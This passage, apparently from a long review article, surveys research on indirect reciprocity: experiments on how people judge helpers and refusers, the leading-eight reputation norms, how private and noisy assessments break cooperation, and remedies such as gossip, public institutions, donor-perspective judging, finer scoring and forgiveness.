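Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, repeated the donation-game version with 604 people in Japan, who rated donors from 0 to 100. A good recipient had donated in all of the last five rounds, and a bad recipient in none. Participants rated a donor who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than one who refused a bad recipient. They rated a donor who helped a good recipient only about 4 points higher than one who helped a bad recipient. So people take the recipient into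 account when they judge help, but much less than when they judge refusals.

Tateishi and Imada mainly tested whether people make the effort to consider a recipient's reputation only when judging their own group. They assigned participants to one of two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The recipient's reputation affected ratings of helpers about 6 points more when the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group. Group membership didn't change this effect for refusals, so people also considered the recipient's reputation when judging refusals among outsiders.

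The researchers also asked participants whether they would donate to the person they had just rated. Participants were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, even though they had rated the first worse. No existing rule predicts this, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation. They suggest that participants may have disliked people who donate every time, since earlier research found that Japanese people like extreme altruists less than moderate ones. Participants were also more willing to donate to someone who had helped a good recipient than to someone who had helped a bad one, so a good recipient may have made everyone involved look better. No money was at stake, so the answers may be a poor guide to what participants would do.

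### What happens to a reputation that someone already has

In most of these experiments, the person being judged had no prior reputation. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) gave each of the two people in the story a good reputation, a bad one or none, which participants treated as neutral. One person either helped or refused to help the other, which made 18 scenarios, and each participant read one. The researchers classified the ratings for each scenario as good, neutral or bad.

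| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing a good or neutral person | After refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | neutral | good |
| neutral | good | bad | neutral |
| bad | neutral | bad | bad |

Helping anyone raised a person's reputation by one step. Refusing to help lowered it by one step, unless the recipient was bad, in which case it stayed the same. This explains the neutral scores from 2020, since people who have no opinion of a stranger still have none after the stranger refuses to help a bad person.

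Yamamoto and colleagues then tested whether such a norm could sustain cooperation. In their simulation, everyone judges by the table, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, occasional errors and a few newcomers who play at random, people who help anyone rated good or neutral eventually take over, and nearly all requests for help succeed.

The result depends on which strategies can compete. The simulation allowed only the eight that respond to the recipient's reputation and ignore the donor's own. Someone who refuses while their reputation is good and helps while it is neutral never falls below neutral, so everyone helps them, but they help only half the time. Without errors, they gain an average of 2.5 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, while the others gain 2. The players in Zurich who let a perfect score drop and then restored it behaved in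 much the same way, so this kind of cheating is realistic.

### Why the results differ

Memory is the most common explanation for the conflict between experiments. In the 2001 experiment, people had to follow six others for 16 rounds while making their own choices. In the rating experiments, they read one short scene, and Tateishi and Imada made sure they understood it before they answered. People excused justified defection least when they had the most to remember. Tateishi and Imada caution that nobody has tested this directly, and the two kinds of experiment differ in other ways.

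The effect of context also depends on whether people see it without asking. Bolton and colleagues showed it to everyone, including those who would not have looked, and found little effect on how donors treated refusals. The strong effect in the Netherlands came from donors who had asked. The two results are compatible if a minority of people care a good deal about context and the rest ignore it.

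Players also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with judging. Ben saves money by refusing Chidi, and if Chidi has refused someone before, Ben can use that as an excuse whether or not Chidi's refusal was justified. Someone filling in a rating scale saves no money by being harsh. A game will therefore tend to make people look more like image scorers than they are, and a questionnaire may make them look fairer.

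The experiments also differ in the recipients' histories. In the rating experiments with a donation game, a bad recipient had refused five times out of five, which leaves little doubt that they didn't deserve help. In Bolton's experiment, a "bad" recipient had refused once, perhaps with good reason. People may excuse someone for refusing to help a notorious defector but not for refusing to help a person who refused once. But this can't explain the 2001 findings, because the player whom everyone refused there had never helped anybody.

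Okada's students in Japan and Swakman's Dutch students also treated help differently, since only the Dutch gave less to someone who had helped the undeserving. The students in Japan faced simulated partners, most of whom simply counted the last five decisions, so the two groups may have learned different things as they played. Culture may also affect what people hold against others. Giardini and colleagues cite a review of ethnographic texts from 153 cultures that found large differences in which qualities earn a good reputation. In 2021 they called for large experiments using the same scenarios in many societies. The rating experiments of 2020 and 2026 both recruited only in Japan, which is too narrow a sample to support claims about people in general.

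### How well the leading eight fit

The leading eight share four principles, two of which have solid support. People approve of those who help good people and disapprove of those who refuse to help them. Both judgments appear in all the rating experiments, and players in the games act on them. However, one refusal may reduce a good reputation to a neutral one rather than a bad one.

There is little evidence for the fourth principle, that a bad person becomes good again by helping a good person. Of the experiments described here, only the one from 2025 varied the donor's earlier reputation in a way that tests it. In that experiment, helping a good person repaired a bad reputation only halfway. Partial repair need not endanger cooperation, because some of the successful norms with three reputations also restore people in stages.

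Justified defection is the principle with the least certain support. It requires only that good people who refuse a bad person stay good, and the 2025 ratings support that, but they do not show that refusing a bad person earns any credit. Bolton and colleagues also cite a historical example from the economic historian Avner Greif. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, they did not hold it against an agent who cheated him. Results from the games, however, range from clear punishment of justified defectors in 2001 to clear forgiveness among the Dutch participants who looked up the context.

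If people judge as the ratings suggest, their norm is closest to Standing (L1 of the leading eight). Under Standing, helping a bad person is good, and refusing to help one leaves the refuser's reputation unchanged. Stern Judging, which did best in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, has little support, since most people do not seem to think worse of someone for helping a bad person. This is awkward for the theory, because disapproval of such help stops unconditional helpers from spreading and letting defectors invade.

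An experiment to settle the matter would have people play for real money and use real earlier decisions as the recipients' histories. Each donor would meet recipients who had refused to help once, and the computer would decide at random whether the person they had refused was a helper or a persistent refuser. Donors would get this information without having to ask. Their own records would stay hidden, as in half of the Zurich game, so they could not be protecting their reputations. Half would see the history on the screen while deciding and half would have to remember it, and all would rate the recipient and decide whether to help. If memory is the obstacle, only donors who see the history should excuse justified defection in both their ratings and their gifts. If donors excuse it in their ratings but still refuse to help when the history is in front of them, the problem is that they don't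 act on their judgments when acting costs money.

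## What happens when people disagree about who is good?

Disagreement about reputations can undo cooperation even when everyone follows the same norm. The leading eight norms are stable if everyone has the same opinion of each person. Under private assessment, two people who see the same act may judge it differently, because one of them made a mistake or because they already disagreed about the recipient.

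Theorists record such opinions in an image matrix, a table in which each row holds one person's opinions of everybody. Under public assessment all the rows are the same, so one row is enough. Under private assessment the rows can differ, so a town of 50 people needs 2,500 entries, each good or bad. That allows 2²⁵⁰⁰ different matrices, so most researchers have relied on simulations.

### How one mistake spreads

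Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi follow Stern Judging and think well of one another. Ben helps Ana, but Chidi misjudges the act and now thinks Ben is bad. When Ben next needs help, Chidi refuses, as the norm requires. Ana and Ben still think Ben is good, so they judge Chidi bad for refusing him. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) describes the effects of the error up to this point. One more encounter completes the split, when Chidi asks Ana for help and she refuses because she thinks he is bad. Ben approves, but Chidi thinks well of himself and so judges Ana bad. The image matrix is now as follows.

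| | Opinion of Ana | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Chidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | good | good | bad |
| **Ben** | good | good | bad |
| **Chidi** | bad | bad | good |

Under Stern Judging, only another mistake can end this disagreement. Chidi disapproves when Ana helps Ben, because he considers Ben bad, and when she refuses to help him, because he considers himself good. Under Simple Standing, the same three encounters would lead to the same matrix, but Chidi would approve the next time Ana helped Ben, because that rule always counts helping as good. He would then help Ana when she asked, and she and Ben would think well of him again.

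In a larger town, Stern Judging has the same weakness. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they disagree about the donor too, whether the donor helps or refuses, unless one of them makes an error. Let *d* be the chance that two people disagree about a third, and suppose that everyone sees every act. The chance that exactly one of two observers errs is *e* = 2μ(1 − μ), or 9.5 percent when μ is 0.05. Once disagreement has settled,

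*d* = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*,

which gives *d* = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. Bad reputations under Image Scoring obey an equation of the same form. Here, though, it is disagreement that spreads until people's opinions agree no more often than coin tosses. A town that starts in full agreement reaches 25 percent disagreement after three or four turns as donor each when μ is 0.05, and after about 17 when it is 0.01.

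Apart from errors, a discriminator earns a good reputation with an observer who shares their opinion of the recipient and a bad one with an observer who doesn't. Since half of all pairs disagree, half of all opinions end up bad. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) defines a person's "goodness" as the share of the town that thinks well of them. In its simulations of Stern Judging, nearly everyone's goodness was close to one half. Under Simple Standing, goodness varied widely and was high for most people. Disagreement doesn't spread under Image Scoring, where observers ignore the recipient, but half of all opinions still end up bad because refusals lead to more refusals.

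### Which of the leading eight survive

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight by simulation. In a population of 50 people, help was worth five times as much to the recipient as it cost the helper. Each bystander had a 90 percent chance of seeing an act, and anyone who saw it had a 5 percent chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. People could follow the norm being tested, help everyone or help no one, and they tended to copy those who earned more. The table shows how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

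| Norm being tested | Followers of the norm | Unconditional helpers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3, Simple Standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8, Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

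Under L3 to L6, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing one another. When a third of the town were defectors, followers of these norms considered between 31 percent (Simple Standing and L4) and 50 percent (Stern Judging) of them good. Once defectors had taken over, a lone follower had less than one chance in a thousand of converting the town. The result for Stern Judging confirms Satoshi Uchida's finding, in *Effect of private information on indirect reciprocity* (2010) and later work, that the norm is too strict when people form their own opinions and make mistakes.

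The figure for Judging is misleading, because its followers came to think everyone was bad and never helped anybody. Under Standing and Staying, unconditional helpers displaced the followers, defectors displaced the helpers, and followers eventually displaced the defectors, restarting the cycle. Under Staying, if everyone begins with a bad reputation, nobody can recover, because a bad person becomes good only by helping a good one.

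Only Consistent Standing did well against both rivals. In every situation, its followers approve of exactly one act, so people who help everyone sometimes lose their good reputation. Even under this norm, people rarely helped in more than 65 percent of encounters. Rivals that differ from it in a single judgment or action may also displace it.

Hilbe and colleagues also calculated how long a town takes to recover if one person wrongly thinks another is bad and nobody makes another mistake. With 50 people, Standing and Simple Standing need 49 to 57 rounds on average, roughly one turn as donor for each person. Stern Judging and Judging need about 175, and 2 percent of the time the town never recovers and one person stays permanently at odds with everyone else, as Chidi was. Lee and colleagues likewise traced the differences in recovery speed to how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad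 recipient. A town with 5 percent errors never goes 175 rounds without a mistake, and when most people see each act, every round produces about two new mistakes.

### Why independent opinions defeat every norm

Simulation results depend on the strategies and numbers that researchers choose. Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved a more general result in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. They showed that no norm under which people help according to reputation can be strictly stable if opinions are statistically independent, meaning that knowing Chidi's opinion of Ana doesn't help predict Ben's opinion of her. Opinions are independent in this way when a single randomly chosen person observes each act.

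Suppose one person in a town deviates from its norm and helps a share *p* of the people who ask. However elaborate the deviant's rule for choosing whom to help, it can depend only on the deviant's own opinions. Since these are unrelated to the observer's, the deviant seems to help the same share *p* of the people the observer considers good and of those the observer considers bad.

The chance that the observer judges the deviant good therefore rises or falls in a straight line with *p*, and so does the chance that other people help the deviant. We can write that chance as *P*₀ + *pP_b*, where *P*₀ is the chance of receiving help for someone who never gives any. Over one turn as recipient and one as donor, the deviant gains

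*b*(*P*₀ + *pP_b*) − *cp* = *bP*₀ + (*bP_b* − *c*)*p*.

The deviant's payoff changes linearly with how often it helps, so helping only some people can never beat both helping everyone and helping no one. If *bP_b* is greater than *c*, the deviant does best by helping everyone, and if it is smaller, by helping no one. If *bP_b* equals *c*, everyone earns the same whatever they do, as under generous scoring, so rival strategies can spread by chance.

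The quantity *P_b* is the reward for helping, measured as the increase in the chance of being helped:

*P_b* = *x*[*hr_G* + (1 − *h*)*r_B*].

As before, *x* is how much more likely a good person is than a bad one to receive help, and *h* is the share of all opinions that are good. *r_G* is how much helping, instead of refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation when the observer thinks the recipient is good. *r_B* is the same quantity when the observer thinks the recipient is bad, and it can be negative.

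Under Stern Judging, *x* is 1, *r_G* is 1 − 2μ and *r_B* is −(1 − 2μ), so helping does as much harm with one kind of observer as it does good with the other. This leaves

*P_b* = (1 − 2μ)(2*h* − 1).

To find *h*, we again compare donor and observer. They agree about the recipient with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)², and the donor is then judged good unless there is an error. They disagree with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*), and then only an error gives the donor a good reputation. So

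*h* = [*h*² + (1 − *h*)²](1 − μ) + 2*h*(1 − *h*)μ.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is *h* = 1/2, which makes *P_b* zero. An observer is as likely to disapprove of help as to approve of it. A donor gives up *c* and on average gets nothing in return, however valuable the help is, so defectors do best.

Simple Standing fails in the opposite way. Its observers approve of any act towards a bad recipient, so helping never harms a donor's reputation, and *P_b* is (1 − 2μ)*h*. With a 5 percent error rate, *h* is 0.81 and *P_b* is 0.73. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, a donor who helps gives up 1 and gets back 2.2 on average, whatever they think of the recipient. Unconditional helpers therefore do better than people who follow the norm.

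Murase and Hilbe extend the argument to any number of reputation labels and to norms that take the donor's own reputation into account. It also holds when deviants are common. Someone who helps at random, exactly as often as everyone else does on average, looks the same as a follower and earns the same, so such people can become common by chance. But the proof covers only towns with at most two strategies. Earlier work suggests that a mixture of Simple Standing and unconditional helpers can resist defectors, but nobody knows whether that mixture would survive a wider range of rivals.

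### When many people see the same act

In the 2023 paper that follows a single error, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki showed that cooperation can be stable under private assessment. They let all 16 second-order rules compete, assuming that everyone helps only those they think good. Three rules can resist every rival under some conditions: Simple Standing, Shunning, and a rule by which everyone is always bad. When errors are rare, people under Shunning help only about as often as errors occur, so nobody gains much. Under Simple Standing, people refuse requests at only about twice the error rate, or 2 in 100 when 1 percent of judgments are wrong.

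This is consistent with Murase and Hilbe's theorem because everyone in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model sees every act. If Chidi thinks Ana is bad because he saw her refuse someone, Ben probably saw it too and thinks the same. So Chidi's opinion of Ana helps him predict how Ben will react if Chidi helps her, and acting on that opinion can benefit him.

Murase and Hilbe measure this connection, which they call opinion synchronization, by *h_G*, the chance that one person thinks Ana is good given that another person does. *h_G* equals *h* when opinions are independent and 1 under public assessment. They show that a donor's best way of acting depends only on *h*, *h_G*, the norm, and the benefit and cost of helping, not on other details of the image matrix.

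For Simple Standing, conditional help is the best choice if

1/[(1 − 2μ)*h_G*] < *b*/*c* < [1 − μ − (1 − 2μ)*h_G*]/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)(1 − *h_G*)].

Defectors do better than people who follow the norm when the benefit is below the lower limit, and unconditional helpers do better when it is above the upper limit. With 5 percent errors, *h_G* is 0.81 when one person sees each act. Both limits are then 1.37 times the cost, so the norm is not stable at any benefit. When everyone sees each act, *h_G* rises to 0.94, and the norm is stable if the benefit is between about 1.2 and 2.0 times the cost. Under public assessment, the norm is stable whenever the benefit is above 1.11 times the cost, with no upper limit.

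The next table applies these formulas to the usual example, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 5 percent errors. It shows what each person gains over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| | Everyone shares one opinion | Everyone sees each act and judges privately | One person sees each act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple Standing** | | | |
| Follower | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Lone unconditional helper | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
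| Lone defector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| **Stern Judging** | | | |
| Follower | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lone unconditional helper | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lone defector | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Seeing the same acts does not increase agreement under Stern Judging, because disagreements spread faster than shared experience can remove them, and *h_G* stays at one half. The norm would be stable at these values only if *h_G* exceeded 0.69, so people would need another way to align their opinions, such as gossip. Simple Standing keeps most people in agreement, but unconditional helpers now earn more than its followers, whereas they earned less under public assessment.

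The upper limit is easy to explain when errors are rare. If 1 percent of judgments are wrong, a follower of Simple Standing refuses two out of 100 requests, which saves 2*c*. Some observers disapprove of those refusals, so the follower misses out on help about two times in 100, compared with once for an unconditional helper. The follower therefore loses one benefit, *b*, and does better than the unconditional helper only if *b* is less than 2*c*.

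### The leading eight in three groups

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) extended the analysis to the other six of the leading eight, again assuming that everyone sees every act. They tested each norm only against unconditional helpers and defectors. The norms fall into three groups according to how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient.

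| Norms | Good donor who helps a bad recipient | Bad donor who helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when errors are rare | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, Simple Standing, L4, Staying | good | varies | nearly complete | if *b* is between 1 and 2 times *c* |
| Consistent Standing, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | over a wider range |
| Stern Judging, Judging | bad | bad | half or less | never for Stern Judging, only at very high benefits for Judging |

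If a good donor helps someone whose reputation is in dispute, observers who follow a norm in the top row all approve, so the disagreement doesn't spread to the donor's reputation. Observers who follow a norm in the middle row disagree about the donor, but if that donor later helps anyone, those who thought the donor bad change their minds. Under Stern Judging and Judging, a bad donor who helps someone becomes good only in the eyes of observers who think well of the recipient, so nothing stops disagreement from building up.

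These results look more hopeful than those of Hilbe and colleagues, who found that Simple Standing almost never prevailed. In their main simulations, the benefit was five times the cost, well above the limit of about two, so unconditional helpers could displace followers of Simple Standing. A lone unconditional helper had about a 10 percent chance of taking over, five times what luck alone would give. The high benefit doesn't explain everything, since Simple Standing also did badly when they varied the benefit.

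The rest of the gap arises because the two groups asked different questions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a few deviants could do better in a very large town that already follows the norm. Hilbe and colleagues simulated small towns, where chance can let defectors spread, and asked how often the norm prevailed in the long run. Simple Standing can sustain cooperation for a while but can't easily restore it.

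### Strict and lenient norms

Under public assessment, strict norms keep unconditional helpers from spreading. They can do this without harming followers, who never intentionally help anyone the town considers bad.

Under private assessment, a donor who follows the norm may help someone they think is good but an observer thinks is bad. With Simple Standing, 5 percent errors and everyone watching, this happens in about 5 percent of encounters for any given observer. Observers who follow Simple Standing approve of the help, so the disagreement about the recipient doesn't spread to the donor. If they used Stern Judging, they would condemn the donor, and the town would then disagree about the donor as well.

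But leniency also protects people who help everyone, and those people weaken the incentive to be good. Murase and Hilbe tested norms between the two by letting observers approve of helping a bad recipient only some of the time. In a town of 100 people with 2 percent errors, approving about half the time was enough to make 90 percent of opinions good. It also made conditional help the best choice over a wider range of benefits than always approving did. Such a norm is still somewhat strict with unconditional helpers, but disagreements end quickly enough to keep most people in good standing.

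People's own judgments seem closer to the lenient end, since participants in the Japanese rating experiments mostly approved of helping a bad person. This leniency is a weakness if everyone agrees about who is bad, but less of one if neighbours often disagree. But the participants all read the same description of the recipient, so the experiments don't show how people judge help when they know others see the recipient differently.

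## What could bring people's opinions into line?

Helping people according to their reputations is worthwhile only if one person's opinion of someone is a good enough guide to what others think, and when people judge alone it often isn't. Theorists have proposed several remedies, including some in which people share their opinions and others in which they don't communicate but judge in a way that stops disagreements from spreading.

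### How much gossip is enough?

Many theorists have justified public assessment by supposing that people gossip until they agree, without modelling the gossip. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models it explicitly. Each person watches every other person act once towards a random recipient and forms a private opinion of them. Everyone then gossips for *T* rounds. In each round, everyone consults a random peer about each person and adopts that peer's opinion. Then they watch new acts, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

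Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 think Ana is good. If people copy the opinions of others chosen at random, that number drifts up or down each round until all 100 hold an opinion that traces back to one person. Population geneticists use the same equations for gene variants that die out by chance. After *T* rounds in a town of *N* people, the chance that two people disagree is exp(−*T*/*N*) times what it was at the start.

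Gossip of this kind helps because donors and observers then go by the same opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion more accurate. If the gossip went on forever, there would be a 60 percent chance that the whole town ended up thinking well of Ana and a 40 percent chance that it ended up thinking badly of her.

Under Stern Judging, the benefit of help must exceed the cost by as much as under public assessment, and the town must also gossip long enough. If *r* is the benefit divided by the cost and donors never fail to give help they intended, the second condition is

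*T*/*N* > ln{[2 − *r*/(*r* − 1/(2 − 2μ))] × *r*/(*r* − 1/(1 − 2μ))}.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an error rate of 5 percent, a town of 100 people needs 23 rounds. The table shows what people gain from one turn as donor and one as recipient when everyone else is a discriminator.

| Rounds of gossip | Opinions that are good | Discriminator | Lone unconditional helper | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
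| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 23 | 61% | 1.22 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 74% | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 88% | 1.76 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 95% | 1.90 | 1.72 | 0.29 |

At 23 rounds, discriminators barely beat defectors, and donors still refuse two requests in five. Simple Standing needs about 92 rounds at the same values. Observers using this norm never condemn help, so opinions have to agree very closely before discriminators do better than people who help everyone.

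The amount of gossip needed grows quickly with the size of the town. With 23 rounds in a town of 100, each person hears about 2,300 opinions for every fresh look at their neighbours. In a town of 1,000, they would need 224 rounds and hear about 224,000 opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that in an infinitely large population, no finite amount of this gossip would change the level of agreement.

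Listeners also make mistakes. At the highest noise level in Kawakatsu and colleagues' main results, listeners in a town of 100 would reverse 1.75 percent of what they hear. An opinion passed through 23 people would then arrive reversed 28 percent of the time. Noise increases the amount of gossip a town needs, and it raises the minimum benefit at which cooperation can be supported, even with unlimited gossip.

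Mistakes in gossip can help if most of them go in the same direction. Under Stern Judging, a tendency to turn bad reports into good ones reduces the amount of gossip a group needs. When there is a lot of noise, a strong tendency to turn good reports into bad ones also helps, because it too produces agreement, but a slight tendency does harm. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, turning good reports into bad ones only makes defectors harder to keep out.

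### Gossip in experiments and daily life

*Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?* (Gilson, 2024) reports that a few hundred Americans who wore recording devices spent an average of 52 minutes a day discussing people who weren't there. If it takes five seconds to pass on an opinion, 2,300 opinions would take about four days at that rate, and the 224,000 opinions in the larger town would take about a year.

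What people gossip about also fits the theory fairly well. Giardini and colleagues describe a study that sampled gossip in a Dutch community over ten days. Most of it could help a listener judge how trustworthy, warm, competent or dominant someone was. Players in laboratory games tend to gossip about defectors, and observers found that Californian cattle ranchers and college rowing teams often gossiped about members who fell short of the group's expectations.

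Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested whether gossip can replace direct observation. Students played a helping game and wrote comments about each other's behaviour for other players to read. Players who had helped more received more favourable comments, and readers gave more to people with favourable comments, so gossip passed on reputations reasonably well. Comments also influenced readers who could see for themselves what the person had done, as we would expect if gossip aligns opinions. This influence also gives liars a chance to mislead people.

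Researchers disagree about how serious a problem lies are. In the gossip model, everyone has the same bias and applies it to everyone, whereas a real liar may disparage a single rival. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reaches the conclusion given in its title. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* argues that gossip spreads because people take care to cooperate with those who might talk about them. This gives people a reason to gossip, but not to be honest.

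Listeners can protect themselves from false reports by asking several people, and *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers this cross-checking as a possible safeguard. If one report in five is false and Chidi goes by the majority of three independent reports, he is wrong about one time in ten. But in the gossip model, people come to agree by copying each other's opinions, so their reports are not independent. The more gossip has aligned their opinions, the less Chidi learns by asking several of them.

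### Announcing reputations

A town can avoid most of this talk if everyone asks the same source. Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled gossip in which each person has some probability of consulting the same member of the town and otherwise keeps their own opinion. This is mathematically equivalent to gossip between peers, and in a town of 100, a chance of about 80 percent of consulting the source has the same effect as 100 rounds of peer gossip. In the usual example, a 45 percent chance is enough to make cooperation stable, whatever the size of the town.

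*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius et al., 2021) studies a formal version of this remedy, an institution that monitors people and broadcasts their reputations. If everyone follows its announcements, assessment is public again and the leading eight norms are stable. Online markets already use something similar, since buyers see a seller's published rating instead of asking around.

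Someone has to pay for the institution's monitoring, and people have to trust it. If Ben's neighbours judge him separately and one makes a mistake, the others still help him, but if the institution makes the mistake, everyone who follows it refuses him until he next acts as a donor. A false judgement by an official who takes bribes has the same effect.

### Judging from the donor's point of view

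Suppose Ana thinks Ben is good and helps him, while Chidi thinks Ben is bad. Under Stern Judging, Chidi disapproves of Ana. If he judged her by her own opinion of Ben instead, he would approve. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) modelled this in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. Judging this way stops disagreement about Ben from spreading to Ana, even if people never agree about him.

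Kawakatsu and colleagues show that when observers judge from the donor's point of view with a given probability, the effect is the same as when donor and observer both consult a shared source with that probability. Their formula therefore gives the minimum probability for each remedy. The table assumes Stern Judging and 5 percent errors.

| Benefit divided by cost | Rounds of gossip in a town of 100 | Chance of consulting a shared source | Chance of taking the donor's point of view |
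|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | 66% | 44% |
| 3 | 23 | 45% | 20% |
| 5 | 13 | 34% | 12% |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 6% |

Judging this way one time in five seems a modest demand. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also found that the habit can spread, because people who have it can do better than those who don't.

But Chidi has to know what Ana thinks of Ben, and he can't work that out from what she did. If he took every refusal as a sign that the donor thought badly of the recipient, he would excuse every refusal, including those of defectors. He needs to have heard Ana's opinion beforehand, which usually means that someone told him. There is also little evidence on whether people make this allowance, and the Japanese rating experiments did not test it.

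### Keeping a finer score

The other remedies do not require anyone to talk. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with scores from −5 to +5. An observer adds one to the donor's score after an act they approve of and subtracts one after an act they disapprove of. When observers apply one of the leading eight norms, they count anyone with a score of 0 or above as good.

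When observers use a range of scores instead of two labels, a single misjudgment rarely changes how they treat someone. Suppose Ben always acts well and an observer misjudges 5 percent of his acts. With two labels, Ben looks bad to this observer one time in 20. With three scores, from −1 to +1, he looks bad one time in 381, and with eleven scores, about one time in 47 million. Towns also recover faster from a disagreement. In a town of 50 people using Stern Judging, recovery takes about 65 rounds instead of 175.

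Schmid and colleagues used these scores to repeat the earlier evolutionary simulations, with the same rivals, benefit, cost and error rate.

| Norm | Share of time it prevailed, two labels | Share of time it prevailed, eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 30% | over 80% |
| Consistent Standing | 89% | over 80% |
| Staying | 24% | over 80% |
| Judging | 50% | nearly 70% |
| Simple Standing, L4, L5, Stern Judging | under 1% each | little better |

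Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying produced cooperation in almost 90 percent of encounters, and in about 85 percent when the error rate was 10 percent. Under the four norms in the bottom row, defectors can still restore their reputations by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues propose a further principle for private assessment, that observers must not be "gullible" in this way.

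Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of possible scores. On a longer scale, followers of a norm agree more closely about one another, but they also take longer to stop helping a defector. Someone with a score of +5 has to refuse six times before an observer stops helping them. Consistent Standing prevailed 89 percent of the time with two scores but only 46 percent with three.

A long scale also protects people who cheat a little. In the usual example, with nearly everyone in good standing, someone who refuses three requests in ten at random would look good to others 99 percent of the time and gain 2.27, compared with about 2 for people who follow the norm. The simulations did not include such occasional cheaters.

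People seem to judge in degrees. The 2025 rating experiment found three levels of reputation, but it was not designed to show whether people use finer scales. Schmid and colleagues note that limits on what people can process make it hard to use many categories.

### Generosity

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested whether generous judgments and generous acts could remedy disagreement under the leading eight, and found that they mostly make matters worse. Forgiveness can, however, repair the damage that errors do to simple scoring.

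The researchers first simulated a town of 90 people, with equal numbers of Standing followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. Observers misread 5 percent of acts, and the probability of generosity was also 5 percent.

| | No generosity | Generous judgments | Generous acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followers whom other followers think bad** | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| **Defectors whom followers think good** | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

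Surprisingly, generous judgments lead followers to think worse of one another. If Ana privately forgives a defector and helps him, Chidi thinks worse of her for helping someone he considers bad. If Ben then refuses to help the same defector, Ana thinks worse of Ben. Private forgiveness therefore adds to the disagreement. Generous acts don't cause this confusion because everyone can see them, although some of the help goes to defectors.

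When strategies could spread, generous judgments reduced cooperation under every norm that had produced any. Under the Standing norm, they raised the share of defectors from 65.8 to 78.6 percent. Generous acts increased cooperation only under Staying, and worked best when donors forgave about 8 percent of the time. Even then, defectors prevailed most of the time.

This differs from the result for generous scoring because, under simple scoring, helping always improves the donor's reputation, so a forgiving donor gives up only the help itself. Under many of the leading eight, a donor who helps someone bad may also lose their good reputation with observers who disagree. Forgiveness might work better if people coordinated it. The researchers suggest that an apology could do this, since it would tell everyone at once that someone deserves another chance.

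### Look twice, forgive once

Observers can also wait for more evidence before they judge. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models observers who consider several of a person's acts and tolerate some bad ones. In the simplest version, called "look twice, forgive once", an observer watches two acts and considers the person bad only if both were bad. As Mari Kawakatsu explains in Lab Manager, people often look at several things someone has done and ask whether they were mostly good or mostly bad.

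Forgiveness matters as much as the second look. The table shows how many opinions are good once reputations have settled, if everyone judges by Stern Judging, each observer watches different acts, and 5 percent of judgments are wrong.

| How observers judge | Opinions that are good |
|---|---|
| One act | 50% |
| Two acts, both must be good | 32% |
| Two acts, one must be good | 99.7% |

If observers require two good acts, a mistake or disagreement about either one is enough to ruin a reputation. When only one of the two has to be good, a reputation is ruined only if both judgments go wrong, so almost everyone thinks well of everyone else and disagreements seldom start.

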